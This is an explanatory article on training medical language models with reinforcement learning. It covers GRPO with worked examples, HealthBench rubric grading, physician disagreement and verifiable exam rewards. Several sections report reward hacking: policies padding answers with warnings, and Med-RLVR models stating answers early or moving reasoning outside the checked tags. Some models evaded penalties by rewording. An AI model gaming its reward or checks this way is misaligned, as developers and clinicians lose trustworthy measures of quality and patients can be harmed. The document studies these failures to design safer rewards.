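# Reinforcement learning for medical language models: designing rewards, testing results and safeguarding patients

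## How reinforcement learning trains a medical language model

A medical language model is a large language model that developers have adapted for health care. Large language models are programs that write text one short fragment, or token, at a time. Developers usually start from a general model that has already learnt from a vast body of text. Such a model can discuss chest pain fluently and still miss that a particular patient's chest pain needs an ambulance. Further training, including reinforcement learning, aims to correct such failures. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, a person or a program scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy and the score the reward.

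AI companies do this work for the general public. More than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company works with over 260 physicians, who review sample answers, describe what a good one would contain and point out failures. Their feedback becomes marking criteria. Clinicians also use AI for medical questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, for clinical queries and 15.6% used ChatGPT. University and company laboratories build models for narrower jobs, many involving records. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, including systems that draft radiology reports, operate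 electronic health records and label patients' outcomes in bulk.

The type of task matters a great deal for training because a program can check some answers, such as the latest potassium result pulled from a record, but cannot check in the same way whether a reply to a frightened parent was good.

### Imitation, preference and verification

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the training after the general stage into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many models go through all three.

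In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect questions with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. SFT is the quickest way to teach a model the format of a discharge letter or an X-ray report. It is limited by its training data, which contain only what somebody has already written down and no bad answers marked as bad.

In preference training, a person, or sometimes another model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then usually train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. (Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly.) Preference training captures qualities that are hard to write rules for, such as tone and clarity. According to Zhu and colleagues, it produced better radiology reports than SFT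 alone, with fewer invented findings. However, people sometimes prefer a confident, kindly answer to a more accurate one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, rather than opinion, to score a model's answers. The program compares each answer with a known key, or runs a test on it, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Med-RLVR*, an early medical example from Microsoft Research, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. The reward was −1 for an answer in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong option and 1 for the right one. The model received no examples of medical reasoning.

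On new questions from the same exam source, the model trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did about as well as one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data. On 818 health questions from a different test, it was about 8 percentage points more accurate. Part of that gap may be because the RLVR model wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the SFT model answered straight away. Still, Lambert describes a controlled study outside medicine with the same pattern. Models learnt to follow street directions given as north or east, and were then tested on directions given as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

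### GRPO step by step

Zhang and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that network's estimate with the average score of several answers the policy gives to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the method widely known. In that paper, a model that learnt only from rewards for correct answers and proper format improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a hard mathematics competition.

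Take a question from the exam set in *Med-RLVR*. A woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has burning when she urinates, with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. Which drug is best? The correct option is nitrofurantoin. Suppose the policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Drug chosen | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nitrofurantoin | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | Ampicillin | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
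| 3 | Doxycycline | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | Nitrofurantoin | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The last column is what drives learning. The formula is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the division gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. (This follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared differences over all four answers. Software that divides by three instead would give about ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

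The training software then changes the policy's weights to make every token in answers 1 and 4 slightly more probable and every token in answers 2 and 3 slightly less probable. All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so if answer 1 reached nitrofurantoin through a false statement about the kidneys, the update reinforces that statement too.

Clipping and a KL penalty limit how much the policy changes. Clipping compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio of the two leaves a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. The cycle then repeats with new questions. DeepSeek-AI used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers per step, and ran 10,400 steps.

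A reward of 0 or 1 does not distinguish one wrong answer from another. In the example, ampicillin and doxycycline both earn −1, yet a doctor would not call them equal mistakes. Ampicillin is generally safe in pregnancy but often fails because many of the bacteria resist it. Doctors avoid doxycycline at this stage because it can affect the baby's teeth and bones.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.01 can affect the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but Lambert points out that the division also gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one answer in four is right, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about +1.73, against +0.75 without the division.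 That extra weight can be useful because the policy may have the most to learn from questions it almost always gets wrong.

Now suppose all four answers choose nitrofurantoin. Every reward is 1, so every difference from the mean is zero. The same happens if all four answers are wrong. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the usual remedy of setting all the advantages to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when the rewards are equal, the part of the objective that depends on reward has no gradient, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still has an effect. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts whose answers all receive the same reward zero-variance prompts.

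This problem is worst for rare errors. If a policy gives a dangerous answer to a question once in a hundred independent tries, a group of 16 answers will contain no dangerous answer about 85% of the time, and training on those groups does nothing to remove the error. At the other extreme, a policy that never recognises a certain emergency produces no good answer for GRPO to reinforce.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

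GRPO works with any numerical reward, not just 0 or 1, so developers can use it on medical tasks that have no answer key, provided they can find something to measure. That measurement is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality they want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving that quality, or while making it worse.

Suppose a team wants cautious answers and rewards each answer for the number of warnings it contains. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish three-year-old, and the policy's four answers contain 1, 2, 3 and 6 warnings. The mean is 3, and the advantages are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. The update pushes the policy most strongly towards the answer with six warnings, even if the parent has to hunt through them for the dose. It pushes the policy most strongly away from the answer with one warning, even if that was the warning that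 mattered, about other medicines that also contain paracetamol. Over many steps, the policy writes ever longer lists of warnings while the reward curve climbs steadily. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the updates favour whatever scored higher.

Early in such a run the answers may improve, since one sensible warning is better than none. Lambert writes that in over-optimization, true quality typically rises with the proxy for a while, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. He links this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

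Over-optimization differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training questions and does badly on new ones. The policy that learnt to add too many warnings will also do so on new questions, and still score well. Only a different measure, or a clinician who reads the answers, will therefore expose the problem, because new questions scored the same way won't.

More sophisticated proxies have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues warn that a policy could pass a check for compliance with guidelines by always recommending the safest follow-up interval, however urgent the case, or a check for complete reports by filling every field with boilerplate. They did not measure either problem. Outside medicine, DeepSeek-AI saw policies exploit learned reward models in large training runs, so it did not use these models for reasoning tasks. For general conversation, where it had little choice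 but to use them, it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

Multiple-choice exam questions are easier to grade, because a program can compare the model's letter with the correct one without any judgement. But a high exam score is a proxy for good care, and the case of the patient at 22 weeks doesn't come with a list of six options to choose from.

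### HealthBench

Many experiments on open-ended medical answers mark them with HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, most with several turns, and the model under test writes the next reply. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria written by physicians. *Medmarks* (2026) counts 48,562 distinct criteria across seven themes. A language model wrote most of the conversations, based on types of situation that physicians had listed. Later work often uses two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 examples and 34 criteria that several physicians validated, covering critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult examples.

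*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a scoring system in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, but never zero. Positive criteria describe what a reply should do, and negative criteria describe what it should avoid. A reply's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points. For example, a rubric might have positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4, and a negative one worth −8 for false reassurance. A reply that meets the first two but also gives false reassurance scores (10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20, or 0.4. A reply that gives false reassurance and meets none of the positive criteria scores −0.4. The overall result is the average score across conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

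A language model, which papers call a judge, verifier or grader, does the marking. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which marks each criterion in a separate call and returns true or false. Under the instructions reproduced in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the grader returns true for a negative criterion such as "Is overly verbose" when the reply has that fault, so a good reply should get false.

The scoring procedure is repeatable. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it and scored GPT-4.1 at 0.157 on HealthBench Hard, close to OpenAI's published 0.16. They also extracted 610 conversations about mental health and tested 20 models on them, and the best scored only 0.627. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench's companion set of human judgements. Flathers and colleagues add that a score measures how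 well replies meet rubrics on fixed conversations and is not evidence that a model is safe for clinical use.

Researchers now use HealthBench to train models as well as test them. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), for instance, uses 2,000 of the conversations for training and 2,500 others for testing. The two sets have nearly the same mix of themes, and their rubrics are similar in size, with about 11 criteria each. A gain on the test set therefore shows that the training carries over to new conversations of the same design, but the gain could come from the model learning what this style of rubric rewards.

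### The order of work

GRPO amplifies differences in reward, including mistaken ones, so most safeguards have to be in place before the first update. The team first decides which parts of the task can be graded reliably and leaves the rest out of the reward. It then builds the reward from an answer key or, where none exists, a rubric. If a language model does the grading, the team compares its grades with those of clinicians before training starts, because the policy will eventually learn to exploit the grader's errors. During training, people read the model's answers as well as monitoring the reward curves. The team then tests the model on measures that were not part of the reward, with separate figures for uncommon cases where a wrong answer could do serious harm. It releases the model only after these tests and repeats the earlier checks whenever it updates the model.

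## Deciding which medical tasks can be graded reliably

Before building a reward, a team has to know how to check whether a response was right. Some medical tasks can be checked with an answer key or a formula. Others have to be judged by the state of a patient's record after the model has acted, criteria written by clinicians, or what later happened to the patient.

One request can include parts that need different kinds of grading. A patient might ask for her last potassium result, a booking for the repeat test, and advice on whether to worry. Only the advice needs clinicians' criteria, so it makes sense to classify the parts of a task rather than whole conversations.

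### Answer keys and formulas

MedCalc-Bench is a public test in which a model calculates one of 55 medical scores or quantities from a patient's notes. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) points out that an explicit equation or scoring rule defines each one. The model therefore has to find the right values in the notes and apply the rule exactly.

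According to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), MedCalc-Bench accepts answers within 5% for equations but requires an exact match for rule-based scores. If the correct estimate of kidney function is 60, the test accepts any answer from 57 to 63. CURB-65, a rule-based score for how dangerous a case of pneumonia is, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. For a confused 70-year-old who takes 32 breaths a minute and has normal urea and blood pressure, the test accepts only a score of 3.

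A correct grade shows only that the model's number matches the answer key. CURB-65 may still be the wrong score to use, since the patient may not have pneumonia, and the grade doesn't show what a doctor should do about a 3. Grading also assumes that the key is right and that the notes contain every value needed. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that at least 27% of the test's original answers were wrong or impossible to compute. In their version, a model gets credit for declining to answer when the notes lack a necessary value.

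### The state of a record

*FHIR-AgentEval* has 43 tasks in which a model manages appointments and genetic tests on a practice server that holds health records. A program checks the model's reply and what the server contains afterwards. A pass can show, for example, that the right appointment now exists for the right patient, but not that the patient needed it or that the model looked at the relevant results before booking it.

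A grader that checks only the orders a model submits can miss an entire type of error. MedAgentBench has 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated medical record system (*PhysicianBench* (2026) uses a similar system), and its grader applies rules to the submitted orders. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct runs. The grader caught 378 of the errors. It missed all 38 cases in which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check, because the order that followed was the same with or without the check.

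A second program, which examined the steps, caught all 38. But programs like these detect only the errors that somebody wrote a rule for, and this one missed all 60 orders that used a valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral. The original grader had caught all 60.

In training, a reward can reinforce a bad habit that happens to work. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, warn that rewarding only the final action can favour a procedure that fails once the case changes. For example, ordering potassium without checking the latest level works until a patient's potassium is already high.

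### Criteria written by clinicians

Somebody has to compare a visit note with the visit itself to judge whether the note captured what mattered, such as a drug the patient stopped because of side effects. A program cannot decide this by applying a fixed rule. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checks that follow a preset rule and checks that need interpretation. Rubrics such as HealthBench's are for the second kind.

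A good rubric score shows that the marker thought the response met the listed criteria, but it doesn't measure anything the list leaves out. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI-written note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note can pass if no criterion covers follow-up instructions.

The marker's opinion is also less stable than a calculation. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marking written answers as correct or not agreed 80–89% of the time. Chance alone can produce high agreement when most answers are wrong. Only 13.6% of one small model's answers were correct, and two people who each passed that share of answers at random would agree about 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The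 physicians' average kappa for each model was between 0.56 and 0.66.

Agreement also depends on the kind of criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports kappas for individual physicians of 0.64–0.81 on criteria about matching evidence and 0.48–0.69 on criteria about applying it. Criteria that need more judgement will probably give a noisier reward.

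### Patient outcomes

Patient outcomes matter most but are the hardest to use as a reward. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without advice from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Expert reviewers, however, more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate in the group with the model.

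In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains that even much better reasoning may barely change outcomes because many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A trial like this can show average outcomes for two groups, but not whether a particular piece of advice was good, since most patients recover after good and bad advice alike. Rare harms are even harder to detect, and simulations suggested that finding modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

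Patient outcomes are also hard to use as rewards in GRPO, because a patient can follow only one of the answers in a group, which leaves the others with no outcome to grade.

Patient outcomes work well for grading predictions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator, built from the records of 1,414,006 patients, that predicts death and complications after an operation. Its developers could check every prediction because hospitals had recorded which patients died or had complications. The same records can't show whether a patient should have had the operation, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

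### How often physicians disagree

Most advice to patients therefore has to be graded against clinicians' criteria, and its reward depends on how far clinicians agree. In the largest analysis of this agreement, Borgohain and Mariathas studied the human judgements released with HealthBench, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one reply to one conversation with one criterion, and the verdict is either "met" or "not met". The disagreement rate was 22.5% overall and 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals.

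The paper divides the variation in these verdicts into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others in general |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular reply and how a particular physician read it |

A few harsh or lenient graders do not account for most of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed clearly either.

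The 81.8% includes real differences in quality as well as noise, because some replies plainly meet a criterion and others plainly don't, and the statistical model had no separate term for the individual case. A second analysis is more useful here because it examined disagreement directly. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the disagreement, which suggests that rewording the worst criteria would leave most of it in place.

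Cases that physicians will disagree on are also hard to identify in advance. A predictor based on the meaning of the text scored 0.485 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and one based on simple features such as length scored 0.58. To find these cases, a team has to collect at least two ratings of every case.

For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already labelled whether the conversation involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Disagreement was 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where neither was true. Medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference, possibly because physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unsettled. When the history is incomplete, each may imagine a different patient.

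Missing information still explains only a small part of the disagreement, since the uncertainty labels accounted for about 3% of the variation. The study also shows only a correlation, because nobody filled in the missing information and asked the physicians again.

The data have two other limits. Exactly two physicians rated 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements have no majority. And no physician rated the same case twice, so the data cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from each physician's own inconsistency. That inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

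### The ceiling on a grader's measured agreement

Disagreement between physicians limits how accurate any grader can appear. If two physicians judge each of 1,000 cases and disagree on 225, a grader that gives one verdict per case must contradict at least one of them on each of those 225. Even if it matches both physicians on the other 775, it agrees with at most 1,775 of the 2,000 verdicts, or about 89%.

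HealthBench reports a different measure, macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though 77% of the verdicts were "met". Its grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this figure mainly reflects disagreement among the physicians rather than weakness in the grader. They point out that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

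A rough calculation supports part of that argument. If we assume the paper's overall rates and two raters per case, one physician's verdicts would score about 0.68 against another's, so GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 is about what one more physician would get. But the highest possible score under the same assumptions is about 0.86. Disagreement between physicians therefore rules out a perfect score, but does not by itself explain a score as low as GPT-4.1's.

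The ceiling also changes with the material. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, single physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference that two colleagues set, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements. Using an adjudicated reference may explain part of the difference from HealthBench. To interpret a grader's score, the team needs to know what a physician would score on the same cases against the same reference.

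### When two physicians would reward opposite answers

When graders disagree, the reward can push training in different directions depending on who graded the answer. Suppose a 45-year-old woman writes that for three days it has burned when she urinates, and that since this morning she has also had a fever of 38.6 °C and pain in one side of her back. She asks what to do.

Physician A thinks of a kidney infection that a clinic can treat with tablets, and wants her to see a doctor by tomorrow. Physician B thinks of the same infection, but worries that it may be spreading to her blood, and wants her in an emergency department now, where staff can run tests and give antibiotics through a drip. They are equally qualified, and both positions are defensible on what she has written. The policy writes four answers:

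| Answer | Reward from A | Advantage | Reward from B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. See a doctor by tomorrow | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2. See a doctor by tomorrow | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3. Go to the emergency department now | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4. Go to the emergency department now | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

Every advantage that is positive under one physician's verdicts is negative under the other's. The policy learns to send such patients to a clinic if A's verdicts set the reward, and to hospital if B's do. Reward would rise during training in either case, but this would not mean that the policy had become better at medicine.

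If the team averages the two verdicts, every answer gets 0.5, so the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing. If it picks A or B at random each time, the updates cancel out over many repetitions but add noise to training.

This differs from an ordinary marking error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models noisy rewards as a true label that is sometimes flipped, so that a wrong answer earns a reward or a right one doesn't. The kidney case has no agreed true label. Real disagreement is also unlikely to cancel out across a dataset, because noise in practice is often systematic, as *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. If most markers are cautious, for instance, the policy will learn their caution as if it were medical fact.

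### What to do with a contested case

Some disagreements have a right answer, so the team should check for one first. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of whether a note kept an emergency instruction, which someone can check by reading the note. Clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, and in that case they advise keeping the disagreement as information. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) offers a useful way to sort disagreements between two clinicians. An adjudicator decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, differ only in detail, differ in a way that would not affect care, differ in a way that would affect care, or reflect an ambiguous question or record. Only the last two need the choices below.

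**Adding the missing context** is often the easiest repair and, judging by the figures on missing information, it should help. If the woman with back pain has vomited all day and can't keep tablets down, Physician A will probably send her to hospital too. If she is drinking normally, isn't pregnant and has no other illness, B may accept a clinic. Some disagreement will remain, since among the HealthBench cases that physicians had labelled for context, it was still 25.8% where the context was sufficient, against 35.3% where it wasn't. Real patients also leave things out, and a policy trained only on complete histories gets no practice at detecting what is missing. In some cases it is better to leave the information out and reward the policy for asking for it.

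More than two physicians should rate each case, because two ratings can't distinguish a lone dissenter from an even split and often miss disagreement. If one physician in five would dissent, two raters will reveal a disagreement only 32% of the time, while five will reveal it 67% of the time. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had five emergency physicians rate each of 667 cases on a scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. The physicians largely agreed on 450 cases, but on the other 217 their agreement was close to chance.

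More ratings show how much raters disagree, but they may not resolve the disagreement. An expert who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six. Extra ratings also raise costs. Rating every HealthBench case five times would have taken 147,555 ratings instead of 60,896. A team could reserve extra ratings for cases where an error would be dangerous or where the first two raters disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

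The team can keep the spread of labels by recording, for example, that three physicians chose the clinic and two chose the hospital, instead of reducing the five verdicts to one. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the whole distribution so that the model can reproduce the experts' uncertainty instead of showing false confidence. Training on one randomly chosen vote at a time gives the same target on average, but *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that it adds noise, which grows with the disagreement.

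Both papers concern models that learn to predict labels, and the benefit does not automatically carry over to GRPO. If clinic answers earn 0.6 and hospital answers 0.4, the policy gets the most reward by always choosing the clinic. Standard GRPO also removes the effect of how close the vote was, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A group with two clinic answers and two hospital answers gets advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the panel had been unanimous. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so a close vote would at least produce a smaller update.

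A simpler way to preserve the range of physicians' answers is to accept every defensible one. Linzmayer and colleagues let their physicians choose a boundary label when two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable. In the kidney example, both "by tomorrow" and "now" would earn 1, and "stay at home and drink plenty of water" would earn 0. The policy then learns what the two physicians agree on, and it earns the same reward for either answer where they differ.

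**Leaving the case out of training** is the natural choice when nobody can supply the missing facts. Linzmayer and colleagues excluded cases that were too thin to judge, such as one that read only "infant crying 2 hours". A team training a model can also drop a single contested criterion and keep the rest of the rubric.

Some evidence suggests that leaving out contested material can improve training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two language models as graders and cancelled the update for any answer on which they strongly disagreed. With about 5% of answers removed, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.307 to 0.347. But on a smaller set of 1,000 conversations, removing 14% cut the score from 0.314 to 0.251. Removing only 2% also lowered it, to 0.273, so the effect does not change steadily with the share removed. The team also chose the 5%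 setting using HealthBench questions, which may have inflated the result. The graders may not disagree on the same answers as physicians would.

The main objection to leaving out disputed cases is safety. Liu and colleagues warn that their method could discard an answer because one grader correctly flagged a danger that the other missed. The same can happen with physicians. Emergency referrals are among the more disputed themes in HealthBench, so a rule that drops every split case would remove many of the cases where a mistake matters most. A clinician should read the dissenting verdict before a dangerous-looking case is excluded, and the case should stay in the test set even if it is removed from the training set.

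## Rewards for answers with a known key

When a question has one agreed answer, a few lines of code can compute the reward. Developers of medical models have used such rewards mostly on licensing-exam questions, but also on medical images, calculations and patient records. Writing the code is easier than making sure the answer key is right and dealing with what the code doesn't check.

### The recipe

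*Med-RLVR*, the small exam model from Microsoft Research, is the simplest case. The prompt required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and a single letter between another. The reward program checked this layout before it compared the letter with the key, so even a right answer earned −1 if the layout was wrong. When Zhang and colleagues also deducted points for wrong letters, accuracy fell slightly and the model more often gave its answer before reasoning.

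In a more recent version of the recipe, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*InfiMed2*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about scans, microscope slides and diagrams. They trained it three times over on about 19,400 questions, including 1,800 text-only exam questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question. With GRPO, a model learns almost nothing from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong, so the team favoured questions that the model got right three to five times out of eight. They kept a few easy ones so that the model would not lose what it had already learned.

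The InfiMed2 reward weights format against accuracy at 1:9. If the two parts are added, a right answer in the correct layout earns 1.0 and a wrong answer in that layout earns 0.1. GRPO can magnify this small format reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers are all wrong and one of them also breaks the layout. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are about +0.58 for the three answers that follow the layout and −1.73 for the one that doesn't. On questions the model can't yet solve, the advantages therefore depend only on format. Once every answer follows the layout, the format term is the same for the whole group and has no effect.

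Reinforcement learning raised InfiMed2's average accuracy on five tests from 64.80% to 66.73%. All five scores rose, by between 0.7 and 3.6 percentage points. A general model of the same size scored 60.19%, so most of InfiMed2's lead came from the earlier training stages.

### What the key leaves unrewarded

Choosing the option that matches the key doesn't show that a model reasoned correctly. Zhu and colleagues give an example about a patient whose medicines had caused anaemia. Before reinforcement learning, their model chose the right option but attributed the anaemia to a problem with vitamin B12 and misdescribed how one of the drugs works. A reward based on the key would have given that response full marks, although a reader who acted on the explanation could treat the wrong deficiency. After reinforcement learning, the model got both the option and the mechanism right, but one example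 can't show that this happens generally.

The key also gives no credit for asking a question. Suppose the safest reply to an exam case is "How well do this patient's kidneys work?" Under the *Med-RLVR* reward, that reply scores −1 because it contains no answer letter, while a blind guess among six options scores about 0.17 on average. A safe fallback, such as telling the patient to see a doctor today because the cause is unclear, is penalized in the same way. Exam questions supply all the facts needed to answer them, so always choosing an answer doesn't lower a model's test score, but it may harm a patient who has left something out.

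A team could change this by giving "not enough information" its own reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Lowering the reward for a wrong answer to −3 raises that threshold to 75%. Zhang and colleagues penalised wrong answers but offered no option to decline, so we can't tell from their result whether such a scheme would work.

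### Two exploits and the penalties against them

Zhang and colleagues also followed how the responses changed during training. The model ignored the layout at first, then followed it wordily, and later more concisely. It then began taking shortcuts, and for a man with itchy, watery eyes, its entire reasoning was one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. Later, it wrote a long analysis before the opening tag and put only the conclusion in the space meant for reasoning. By the end, most of the reasoning had moved back to its proper place, though some responses still used the shortcuts.

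Neither behaviour reduced the model's reward, because the program checked only for the tags and the letter. The answers could still be right. But a clinician reading the ketotifen response has no reasoning to check, and a model that gives its answer in the first sentence can't use the reasoning that follows to change it. When Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, the model still gave them but worded them differently.

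Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed a penalty for each exploit:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × layout penalty

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a wrong one in the wrong format. For the early-answer penalty, a program measures how similar in meaning the reasoning is to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. A fixed layout penalty applies when too many words come before the opening tag.

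A right answer whose reasoning has a similarity of 0.8 therefore earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. That is less than it would earn with proper reasoning, but still more than a wrong answer with proper reasoning would earn. The list of stock phrases includes "We can conclude the answer is", which is a good way to end a chain of reasoning, so the penalty may sometimes apply to responses that reason properly.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on 1,000 exam questions. They compared each with a version trained without the penalties, on 200 questions from the same exam source and 200 from a different health test:

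| Model and test | Exploit rate without penalties | With penalties | Accuracy without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, different test | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, different test | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly worked on Qwen. Both figures got worse for Llama on a different test, but with 200 questions, a difference of four or five points could be due to chance.

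A bigger problem is that the exploit rate was measured with the same phrase list and word count as the penalties, so a model that had learnt to leak its answer in new words would appear to have stopped leaking it. Independent checks don't resolve this. Two language models scored Llama's responses for reward hacking, and their scores were uncorrelated. Fifteen people preferred the penalised model's responses, but to those of an untrained model rather than one trained without penalties.

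*Scaling is Not All You Need* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes Fleming-R1, a family of medical models whose reward covers only the final answer and the format. The developers left out everything else, including length, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. However, this means that a correctly formatted right answer earns the full reward even if the reasoning is flawed.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

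In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from Oxford, Imperial College London and other universities, scored reasoning entirely with rules. Their model has to separate its first impression from a systematic analysis, then write a conclusion. A right answer earns 10 points, the required structure earns 1, and a conclusion that refers back to the analysis earns 0.5. The model can earn up to 0.5 more depending on how much of its text is relevant rather than, for example, in another language.

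Accuracy dominates this total only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all four answers are right and two of them lack the structure, the rewards are 12, 12, 10.5 and 10.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Structure then affects the policy update as strongly as correctness would in a mixed group. This is useful because the policy would learn nothing from such a group under plain GRPO. But the rule checks only that the conclusion mentions the analysis, so the analysis itself may be false.

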